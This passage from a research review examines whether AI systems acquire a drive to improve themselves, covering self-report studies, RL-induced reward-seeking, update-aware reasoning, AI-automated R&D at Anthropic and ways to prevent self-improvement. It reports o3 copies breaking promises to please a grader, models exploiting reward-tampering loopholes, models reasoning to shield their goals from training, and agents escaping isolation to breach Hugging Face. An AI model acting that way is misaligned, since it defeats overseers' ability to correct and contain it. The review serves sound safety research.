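When Omohundro published his argument in 2007, no machine was capable enough to behave as he predicted. Today's language models can write software and run experiments, so researchers can look for the tendency he predicted and for the caution that Salib predicted. They can ask models about their goals, watch what models do during other tasks, or study which behaviors training strengthens. The training studies have been the most informative so far. They suggest that a model can acquire a motive nobody programmed, but the motive researchers have found is to get high scores rather than to become more capable.

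### Asking the models

For *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic used a language model to write questions for other models, including questions about whether they wanted to improve themselves. Larger models were more likely to say they wanted to acquire resources and keep their present goals. But they were also more likely to repeat a user's opinions back, so it is unclear how much their answers revealed about what they would do.

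Even an accurate answer may not come from self-knowledge. Someone who predicts they will look at their phone tomorrow will almost certainly be right, but the same prediction would be right about nearly everyone. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) therefore compares models' predictions about themselves with their predictions about a generic AI agent. The models seemed to have a theory of how AI systems behave but little knowledge of themselves. Larger models' reports were no more accurate than smaller models'.

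Knowing what AI systems usually do wouldn't help a model much in predicting whether it would upgrade itself in the middle of a job. That is a question about how it acts as an agent, and on tests of such behaviour, about 97 per cent of the reliably measurable variation was specific to the individual model. A general theory is enough for predicting ability, where the figure was only about 4 per cent because models mostly find the same subjects hard.

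The models' self-reports were also flattering, with estimated rates of harmful behaviour about 0.15 lower for themselves than for a generic agent. A model that classed unrequested self-improvement as harmful would probably understate how inclined it is to attempt it. Researchers can improve a model's predictions about a particular behaviour by training it on records of that behaviour, but the training also changes the behaviour, so the predictions partly describe how the model behaved before training.

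A model may also assert claims it knows are false when instructed to. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1, one of its 2026 models, does this more often than other recent Claude models. A company could presumably get such a model to claim to be either ambitious or content.

### Watching what models do

A good experiment on unprompted self-improvement would give an agent an unrelated task, such as sorting out a company's accounts, and a real opportunity to become more capable. The task would have to be long enough to make the time spent upgrading worthwhile. Ideally, the researchers would also run a version in which the upgrade didn't help with the accounts. An agent that upgraded itself only when this helped would have an instrumental reason, while one that did so in both versions would have something closer to a built-in drive.

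Yufei He and colleagues tested for instrumental goals in *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025). They suspected that models trained directly for results would pursue such goals more than models trained to earn people's approval. In one of their early experiments, a model assigned to make money tried to copy itself. Copying itself is closer to acquiring resources than to self-improvement, because each copy is no more capable than the original, although several copies can get more done than one.

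Companies also monitor how their models behave in use. In the same document on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes certain unwanted actions that occurred in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions. These actions were attempts to complete the user's task, not to pursue an independent goal. The monitoring found no cases of long-term strategic deception.

These results are some evidence against a built-in drive, which would probably lead at times to behaviour that didn't help the user. They are much weaker evidence against an instrumental reason for self-improvement, because Omohundro's robot rewrites its search program to win at chess, so it too is only trying to complete its task. Monitoring for misconduct might also miss harmless self-improvement, such as a model writing itself a better search tool halfway through a job, which would probably please the user.

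A model could also know that an upgrade would help and still not attempt it. A LessWrong post, *training agents on the aftermath of their actions*, distinguishes "consequence knowledge" (whether a model can explain what would happen) from "consequence salience" (whether that information affects its choice when it acts). For example, a model might know in the abstract how organizations respond to security incidents but give that knowledge little weight after trying for a long time to get past an obstacle.

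A language model can easily explain that an agent would do a job better with better tools and more computing power, but that doesn't mean the model will interrupt its own work to get them.

### How training creates a habit

XiXiDu and his critics mostly discussed two ways a machine could come to improve itself. Its designers could write the tendency into it, or it could work out that improvement would be useful. Modern training allows a third way, because developers don't write most of a language model's behaviour line by line, and a model can learn a habit without reasoning about whether it is a good idea.

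In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more common. Suppose a model checks its work in 10 per cent of attempts, and succeeds 60 per cent of the time when it checks and 50 per cent when it doesn't. If each round of training reweights the two kinds of attempt in proportion to their success rates, the odds of checking rise by a fifth per round (0.60/0.50 = 1.2). Checking rises from 10 per cent of attempts to about 12 per cent after one round and about 50 per cent after twelve.

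Real training algorithms are more complicated, but they also strengthen whatever tends to accompany success. Nobody programmed this model to check its work, and it never had to conclude that checking was worthwhile. A cat learns in much the same way to scratch at the door, because scratching has got it outside before.

An agent can learn a habit that isn't what earned its reward, as happens in goal misgeneralization. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right through the level instead.

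A habit has to appear before training can strengthen it. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studies this with models that learn to open chests in a simple game. A key usually works, but when it fails, switching to a hammer is sometimes better. Before reinforcement learning, the models closely imitated the games in their training data, and those that had seen enough examples were off by less than two percentage points on average.

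In all six versions of the training, reinforcement learning moved the models toward whichever choice was better, even though most successful games used the key, which might have led the models to stick to it. When switching made up 1 in 23 decisions in the original data, the models learned to switch in nine out of ten runs of one version, and training closed 83 per cent of the gap to the best possible strategy. But when switching was too rare, training strengthened the models' preference for the key and left them worse off than before.

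Training would presumably strengthen self-improvement only under the same conditions: models would have to try it sometimes, and it would have to succeed often enough. If a model tried to improve itself in one attempt out of 10,000, a batch of 16 attempts would have only about a 0.16 per cent chance of including an example. A run of 16,000 attempts would have about an 80 per cent chance of including at least one, but a single example might well not be enough. Many training tasks also give the model no way to become more capable, so there is no self-improvement to reward.

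Models can also pick up tendencies from the text they are trained on. Before reinforcement learning, developers train a language model to predict a vast amount of writing, some of it about AI. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that increasing the share of synthetic documents about misaligned AI made models misbehave noticeably more often. Increasing the share of documents about well-behaved AI reduced misalignment scores from 45 to 9 per cent. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

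If writing about AI can change how a model behaves, then the many texts about machines that improve themselves, including Good's and Omohundro's, might make a model more inclined to try to improve itself. Good and Omohundro's prediction could then come true even if their reasoning were wrong.

### Following the grader

The best-studied motive that training seems to produce is reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. A model can earn high rewards without representing a grader at all, as the agent that runs to the right does.

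Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that wants to please its grader and one that wants to do what its developers intend will usually behave identically. They differ only when the model believes that the grader and the developers want different things. Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, therefore created such beliefs:

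1. They took saved copies of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.
2. They made two versions of each copy and trained both on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one version's documents, the grader preferred one thing and the users or OpenAI's leaders preferred the opposite. In the other's, these preferences were the other way round.
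3. They gave both versions the same tasks and measured how much their behaviour differed.

The documents have to describe a conflict between what graders prefer and what users prefer. If a model learned only that its grader liked a certain style of code, it might reasonably infer that users liked it too and adopt the style to please them. The documents also describe only these preferences, not how AI models behave, so the models can't simply imitate behavior they have read about.

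Before using the method on o3, the researchers tested it on models they had trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leaders. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please.

Some of the preferences were about matters with no right answer, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. On average across 14 coding tests, later copies of o3 sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. When the documents described a conflict that didn't involve the grader, the results changed comparatively little during training.

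A more serious test made the model choose between keeping a promise to its supervisor and breaking it to finish a task.

| Copy of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late copy was more honest than the early one when it believed honesty would be rewarded, and far less honest when it believed the opposite, so its good behaviour seems to have depended on what it expected the grader to reward. Højmark and colleagues also found that training a different OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift toward the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

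The result may not hold for all models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published copies from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. This doesn't disprove the finding about o3, but it is a good reason not to assume that reinforcement learning always produces reward-seeking.

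One possible explanation is that the models' training differed in variety. *Physics of RL*, which uses a mathematical toy model, suggests that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. For example, if developers spread 10,000 training attempts evenly over ten tasks, a trick that works on only one task has 1,000 chances to be rewarded. If they spread them over 1,000 tasks, it has ten. A habit of working out what the grader rewards could help on every task, so it has 10,000 chances in both cases.

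In the toy model, reward-seeking can win even if it is very rare at first, as long as training is diverse enough. The boundary between winning and losing is roughly a straight line when initial frequency and training diversity are both plotted on logarithmic scales, so each time reward-seeking starts out ten times rarer, training diversity has to increase by a roughly constant factor for it to still win.

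Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organizations including OpenAI and Anthropic, offers a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It describes mathematically which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The framework leads to a similar prediction that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

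Greater ability is also useful in many environments, so varied training might favour self-improvement too. The main difference is that a model can try to guess what its grader will reward in almost any task, but it can rarely make itself much more capable before the task ends. Longer tasks would give it more opportunities to do so, as would tasks in which developers ask it to do AI research.

Models learn to take unintended opportunities when training provides them. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* tested this with four games that contained loopholes, including one that let a model tamper with its reward and one that relied on the model's evaluation of itself. Models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. A model might learn to improve itself in the same way if a training environment rewarded it for doing so.

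A reward-seeker could also improve itself as a means of getting reward, depending on which rewards it seeks. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes several motives that training might produce. The classic reward-seeker wants a high reward in the current episode, which is one complete attempt at a task, so it would have no use for an upgrade that took effect afterward.

Other reward-seekers might look further ahead. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model might seek its grader's approval only as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification or gaining future influence. Such a model could benefit from lasting improvements. Their measure doesn't distinguish it from a model that seeks approval for its own sake, so we can't tell from the o3 results how much either would value an upgrade.

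### Models that reason about their own training

Training changes a model according to what it does, so a model that understood this could try to influence its successor through its own behaviour. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports such reasoning in transcripts from standard tests of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model occasionally reasoned that developers might train on its outputs. When deciding what to do, it sometimes took into account that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later, or what kind of agent it wanted to be in future.

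Højmark and Newman call this "update-aware reasoning". They hadn't tried to produce it, and it appeared in tests that mentioned neither training nor future models. GLM-5.3 seemed to believe that the goals it was protecting were the ones its developers wanted. But a model with bad goals could reason in the same way and behave well during training only to keep those goals from being changed.

OpenAI describes similar reasoning by one of its unreleased models in *Update-aware reasoning in an internal OpenAI model* (2026). The model sometimes avoided behaviour that training might reinforce, or added warnings with training in mind. At other times it considered what training might reinforce and went ahead anyway. It also sometimes asked for its outputs to be left out of training, or for an attempt to receive a negative reward. Simple reward-seeking doesn't explain every example, because a model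 that cared only about its reward would be unlikely to ask for less of it.

These models have some of the abilities that self-improvement would require. They can represent that a later version will differ from the present one, and that their actions may affect how. In the reported examples, though, their reasoning is mostly about how the later version will behave, not how capable it will be. This is closer to goal preservation, and to Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent, than to an attempt at self-improvement.

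The observations give Salib's argument some support, since GLM-5.3 sometimes seems to foresee a change in a successor's goals and to let this affect its decisions. But these models were responding to the possibility that training would reinforce bad behaviour, and none was turning down an upgrade that would have made it more capable. A model might well take a small step to protect its honesty and still accept a large gain in ability.

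It is also hard to know how seriously to take the reasoning. Højmark and Newman guess that it grew out of reward-seeking and "metagaming", in which a model reasons about whether it is in a test and what the test rewards. OpenAI found that by the end of capabilities-focused training, such reasoning had sometimes become so elaborate that researchers couldn't easily tell whether a model thought it was in training. A model could also correctly recognize a safety test but misjudge what the test rewarded. Some apparent concern for future models might therefore be an attempt to give the answer an imagined grader would reward.

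Even a model's actions may not show what it is seeking. Suppose a model believes that one answer is right but that its training environment will reward another. It reasons that giving the rewarded answer will make training less likely to erode its honesty, so it gives that answer. The model may be protecting its honesty, though with an answer it thinks is wrong. It may equally be giving that answer because such answers usually earn rewards.

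A model that consistently protected its goals from training would be more likely to resist an upgrade that threatened them. This behavior would be much weaker evidence about whether the model would seek an upgrade that did not threaten them.

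## Can self-improvement happen if the machine has no drive toward it?

A machine can help improve AI without any drive to do so, because people can supply the motive. In a developer-run loop like the one Good imagined, AI systems write code, run experiments and propose changes, much as they would for any other job. A model can help build its successor this way without any preference about whether that successor exists.

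AI companies already run loops of this kind, though people still make many of the decisions. There is fairly good evidence that models now do much of the routine work. It is harder to tell how much this has sped up progress, partly because Anthropic has kept most of the relevant evidence secret.

### How the loop works

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which the company published in June 2026, divides the work of building a leading model into engineering and research. Engineering includes writing code, setting up the computers and overseeing the training. Research means deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next. In outline, one turn of the loop goes like this:

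1. People decide what the next model should do better and which problems to work on.
2. Researchers and existing models suggest changes that might help.
3. The models write the code for experiments, run them and report the results.
4. People decide which results to trust and which changes to adopt.
5. The company trains a new model that includes those changes.
6. The new model takes over the old one's share of the work.

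The process becomes recursive when the new model takes over the work from the old one. If the new model runs experiments better, the next round may go faster, even if the old model had no drive to create a successor.

Models have taken on more of this work as they have become able to work longer without help. Anthropic reports that in March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. A year later, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could complete tasks of about an hour and a half, and a year after that, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour tasks. Each model succeeds about half the time at tasks of these lengths. A person has to constantly supervise a model that can handle only four-minute tasks, but can give a model that handles 12-hour tasks an experiment in the evening and read the results the next day.

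### One cycle in miniature

Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same test, a small version of the self-improvement loop. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks.

Claude starts by choosing something to change, such as the way the program loads its data. It rewrites that part, runs the program and times it. If the new version is faster and passes the checks, Claude can build on it, and if not, it can try something else. Then it repeats the process.

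| Part of the test | Who supplies it |
|---|---|
| The starting code | Anthropic |
| The goal of a shorter running time | Anthropic |
| The correctness checks | Anthropic |
| The choice of what to change | Claude |
| The new code | Claude |
| The trial runs and timings | Claude |

In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

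Anthropic warns that the speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and that real training runs would speed up far less. Comparing the models with one another and with the person is more informative, since they all worked on the same code.

This isn't quite self-improvement, because the small model is not Claude's successor. But the same skill would be useful on the code that trains a successor, and Claude wouldn't need a new motive to use it there. Claude also wouldn't need a proof that a change is useful, which Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires before it rewrites itself, because Claude can run the new code and measure how long it takes.

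METR, a non-profit that tests leading AI models, has tried a similar task with people working alongside AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned participants one of two Claude models and gave them eight hours of their own working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 got in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. This was a pilot on a single task, and it measured the gain from using a better model, not from using AI instead of working without it. Here too, people had set the goal in advance.

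### More code, and perhaps more research

Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic merged as of May 2026, the figure Salvaggio cites. The share was in the low single digits before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

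Some of the extra code is also work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them, and Anthropic had presumably left the errors alone because fixing them wasn't worth that much of an engineer's time.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to estimate how much more research gets done when researchers produce eight times as much code. The increase is less than eightfold because coding is only part of a researcher's job. But if each line is as good as it used to be, several standard economic models all imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled what Anthropic's researchers can do. Others at METR disagree. The estimate depends heavily on the assumption about quality, and many Anthropic staff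 thought that Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and had roughly caught up by the middle of 2026.

Anthropic also asked 130 of its research staff in March 2026 how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, since METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt writes that for a literal fourfold gain, AI would have to be as useful as letting every employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. He considers that very unlikely.

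The trouble is that speeding up one part of a job leaves the rest as slow as before. Engineers know this as Amdahl's law. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it eight times as fast. The researcher then gets through the whole job only about 1.8 times as fast, and even instant coding would not get the figure above two. Anthropic has already run into this problem. Claude now produces code faster than people can review it, so the company has added an automated reviewer. When Anthropic tested the reviewer on past changes, it found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of its website.

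None of this proves that AI-written code is making the models better, because a more capable model writes more code, whatever made it more capable. If Anthropic had trained a much larger model with its old methods, the coding figures would have jumped too.

### Open-ended research

Anthropic has also tested whether agents can do research when nobody tells them which experiments to run. It gave a group of Claude agents an open AI safety problem, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings with one another.

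The score for this problem has a floor and a ceiling. The floor is how well the weak supervisor does by itself, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. Researchers measure how much of the gap a method recovers:

(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Two human researchers recovered about 23 per cent of the gap in a week, and the agents recovered 97 per cent. If the floor were 60 and the ceiling 80, the researchers would have reached about 65 and the agents about 79.

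The agents worked for 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of computing, or $22.50 an hour. Two people each working a 40-hour week would have put in only 80 hours, so the comparison isn't even. But much of the agents' appeal is that companies can run many of them at once. A more serious limitation is that the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. People had also chosen the problem and decided how to score it.

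Another of Anthropic's tests concerns the small choices in a research project. The company found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful direction, showed Claude models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, then compared the model's suggestion with the person's. It judged Opus 4.5's suggestion better 51 per cent of the time and Mythos Preview's better 64 per cent of the time.

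All of these were moments when the person had chosen badly. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the person had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 per cent of the time. If a quarter of a researcher's choices were poor, a model with these scores would improve on about 31 per cent of all choices, which would make it useful to work with but not yet a good replacement for the researcher.

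### Has progress sped up?

If the loop is working, models should be improving faster than they used to. The most thorough attempt to check this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to 2.5 full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

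Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. METR says the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers go faster. That may well be true, but the redactions mean that outsiders can't check METR's main conclusions.

METR's public estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. By this estimate, Anthropic's models have gained points about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

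The real uncertainty is wider than that. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable assumptions about how task difficulty varies give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fit the data about equally well. Most of the METR team settled on around two, but said that 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise them.

The estimate also depends on which models are included. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that released models alone could suggest a single jump when Mythos arrived, with no lasting change in pace. Anthropic's unreleased models make a lasting change more plausible, and including them raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. But when METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR thinks this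 may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

Anthropic may also have had a slow period before late 2025, which would make the later pace look more unusual than it was. The index also mostly covers tasks with clear answers, the kind AI companies find easiest to train for. Anthropic's progress has probably sped up, but the public evidence alone would also fit a modest change.

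### How much of it did AI cause?

METR guesses that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. It thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025, and is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the explanation. If the shares add up, AI would contribute 0.72 and everything else 0.18 to a rise in pace from 1 to 1.9.

Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to set up, and now try many more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though staff saw "signs of life".

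Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses METR's estimate to work out how much AI must be helping each researcher. Cotra works at METR but wasn't part of the project. Progress comes both from better algorithms and from companies training on more chips each year. So if AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up work on algorithms by more than that, perhaps two to three times. This work needs both researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress on algorithms grows with the square root of research labour, so labour must have become four to nine times as productive. Cotra then raises the estimate to about ten times, because researchers have already used up some of the easier ideas.

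In an informal poll, staff said that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast on average. Cotra finds the match striking, but it is weak support because the staff voted with emoji on Slack and METR itself treated the result as very loose evidence. Cotra's estimate also assumes that computing power for experiments has kept growing at about its old rate.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes this assumption. When AI lets researchers produce more ideas, a company has a strong incentive to buy more computing power to test them. Tadepalli uses an equation from Greenblatt in which

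software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles progress. If AI doubles what the researchers can do and computing stays the same, progress becomes 2^0.55, or about 1.46, times as fast. If the company also doubles its research computing, progress speeds up by another factor of 2^0.45, or about 1.37, for a total factor of 2. On a logarithmic scale, 55 per cent of the gain then comes from AI and 45 per cent from computing. Tadepalli applies this split to METR's 80 per cent, which brings AI's share below half.

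| Source of the acceleration | METR's guess | With research computing counted separately |
|---|---|---|
| AI's help with research | About 80% | About 44% |
| More computing for experiments | Not separated | About 36% |
| Everything else | About 20% | About 20% |

METR's statement about computing power doesn't answer this argument, because it concerns the large training runs, not the experiments that lead up to them. But Tadepalli infers the extra computing power from Anthropic's incentives and has no public record of it. Chips are scarce, and Anthropic also needs them to train models and serve customers. If the company could not add computing power for research as fast as its researchers could use it, AI's share would be higher than 44 per cent. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular reports on how companies divide their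 computing power. Reports that separated experiments from training would help settle the matter.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a cause. Without AI, the researchers would have had fewer experiments to run, and Anthropic would have had less reason to buy computing power for them. In that sense AI accounts for both upper rows in the table, and METR's guess could be right. But if Anthropic kept its AI and could get no more chips, it would lose the benefit in the second row, and Tadepalli's figure is the better guide to that case.

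### OpenAI's pretraining record

OpenAI has published a different kind of evidence. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that companies should use perplexity to compare their models, and he published the company's own figures as a first step. Perplexity is a common way to express a language model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen. A model with a perplexity of four is as unsure about the next piece of text as someone choosing among four equally likely options. Models learn to predict text during pretraining, the stage before reinforcement learning.

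OpenAI measured the perplexity of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on part of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the results. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity itself fell by about 2 per cent a year before February 2026 and is now falling by about 14 per cent a year.

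OpenAI's sudden progress doesn't show that AI has made its research seven times as fast. *gw's Shortform* (2026), posted on LessWrong, offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its co-founder Greg Brockman described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company may have solved its problems, applied a backlog of existing ideas, and used computing power that it couldn't use before. gw doesn't insist that this happened, only that any other explanation has to be better than this one. That seems right, particularly since a backlog would explain both the slow early period and the sudden change.

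Loss also leaves out a large part of what makes models useful. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning at all. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, GPT-5.2's loss was little different from that of GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier, although OpenAI's models improved greatly in that time. So AI could speed up an important part of the research without affecting the loss.

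Mowshowitz also mentions Ord's concern that the bend in the data might come from how OpenAI measured it. OpenAI changed how its models divide text into pieces during this period, and it used only a small amount of text for the test. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the bend but doesn't rule it out.

### What people still decide

The developer-run loop greatly weakens the objection that machines have no reason to improve themselves. XiXiDu may be right that no machine will do so unless someone supplies the incentive, but companies supply it every day. Drexler's services could also run the loop. A service that writes training code and then stops has no goals for the future, but a company can use the code to train a better service. Like LeCun's coffee robot, a coding agent that finishes a job has nothing to do until someone gives it another.

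Chalmers's motivational defeaters would still matter. A machine's indifference would not stop the loop as long as the machine did its work, but the loop could stop if the machine refused or sabotaged that work, or if people stopped paying for it. The motives that matter would therefore be largely those of companies, investors and governments, as they were for the first step in Chalmers's argument.

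People also limit the loop by choosing its goals. A model told to make a program faster will not report that the program was a waste of time unless it has some reason to consider the question. If the score is poorly chosen, even very capable agents may find a method that scores well but is of little use elsewhere. People then have to notice this and choose a better score, which takes time and judgment.

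Anthropic argues that research may not be held back very much even if Claude never becomes good at choosing problems. Major new ideas arrive years apart, and in between, researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks and fix it. Each person could therefore direct far more work than before. The company estimates that setting directions makes up a single-digit percentage of the work. If the figure were 5 per cent and AI did everything else instantly, Amdahl's law would allow research to go up to 20 times as fast, and at 9 per cent the limit would be about 11 times.

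These limits are high, but they assume that setting directions takes no longer when there is more to direct. Anthropic's experience suggests that it does take longer, because its staff now come up with far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue, and someone has to choose between them. An experiment that takes minutes to write may also wait days for chips, and a faster programmer can't shorten that wait.

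Models may eventually become good enough to choose the problems too, and they still wouldn't need a built-in drive to improve themselves. A company could just tell a system to build a better model, and the system could work out which problems to solve, which experiments to run and when to start again with the model it had built. Its reasons for each step would be instrumental, like those of Omohundro's chess robot, but improvement would be the assigned task rather than only a means to it. People would have little left to do beyond providing the chips and deciding when to stop.

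## Can developers leave the drive out on purpose, and would that be enough?

Developers could simply decline to give a machine the goal of improving itself. That removes a built-in drive, but the machine may still have an instrumental reason to become more capable, and people can run the loop whatever the machine's goals are. Developers who want to prevent self-improvement may therefore have to do more. They have roughly four options, which they can combine:

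| Measure | How it works | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Add no goal of self-improvement | Nothing in the design asks for it | Instrumental reasons, and people who run the loop |
| Add an aversion to it | The machine treats changing itself as a cost | Improvements that the aversion doesn't cover |
| Choose goals that give little reason for it | Extra ability brings little or no gain | Goals that are less limited than they look |
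| Forbid it without human approval | People decide on each improvement | Careless approval, and developers who ignore the rule |

### Adding no goal of self-improvement

Most software already lacks this goal, because nobody has a reason to give it to a chess engine or a translation app. In the Arbital encyclopedia entry *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent*, Yudkowsky describes deliberately leaving it out of very powerful systems. Developers would build the system from algorithms that people understand, make it powerful by running it on a huge computing cluster rather than letting it rewrite itself, and continuously monitor its processes and the problems it is trying to solve.

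The main benefit of leaving the drive out is that what developers have learned about the machine stays true. If they have found a way to read its plans, it won't replace its planning system with one they can't read. They also don't need to prove that its goals would survive a long series of modifications, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found hard to do.

Yudkowsky doesn't think leaving out the goal of self-improvement is enough. People can't edit their own brains, but they wanted to do arithmetic differently from the way their brains do it, so they built calculators. A machine that would prefer to think differently might also build outside tools to do so, and its overseers might not catch every case. He therefore wants research on machines that are fairly content with how they think, even if developers never intend to let them modify themselves.

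It is also hard to say which changes count. A neural network changes with every step of its training. In the discussion below the entry, a defender of the idea says this is acceptable as long as people still understand what is going on. Today's language models hardly meet that standard, since nobody can reliably read their goals or plans.

A critic in the same discussion sees no meaningful difference between a machine that modifies itself and the AI tools that developers already use to help design AI. The critic argues that if a machine designs a successor against its developers' wishes, they have already lost control of it, so the successor adds little to the problem. But the critic allows that if takeoff were extremely fast, self-modification could turn a local failure into a catastrophe. The distinction seems worth keeping because people who fear an intelligence explosion have this case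 in mind, and because a company can probably switch off a disobedient machine that isn't becoming more capable.

The defender also expects AI that designs AI to be no help at all in controlling the result. The defender's example is Eurisko, an early program that improved itself to some extent but left all the problems of control to its creator, Douglas Lenat. The critic thinks this claim is too strong, and the success of Anthropic's agents on a safety problem is some evidence for the critic's view.

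### Adding an aversion to it

Developers could go further and try to stop the machine from improving itself even when it has a reason to. Omohundro considered two ways of doing this in his 2008 talk and thought both would fail.

Developers could try to keep the machine away from its own code, for example with barriers in the operating system. He answered that an intelligent machine will treat the barriers as problems to solve if changing itself would serve its goals. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent incident that gives this some support. OpenAI had set roughly 1,200 agents to work on cybersecurity tests, isolated from one another, but the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained internet access without authorization, and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to obtain private information.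 They weren't trying to improve themselves, though, and finding ways past barriers is much of what a cybersecurity test involves.

The other way is to give the machine an aversion, so that the thought of changing its source code makes it feel "nauseous". Omohundro replied that the machine would treat the aversion as another problem to solve. It could build a proxy, a separate agent that does the computations the aversion prevents. It could also add a new layer of software on top of its code and make its changes there. He concluded that it is "a hopeless task" to try to keep such systems from improving themselves.

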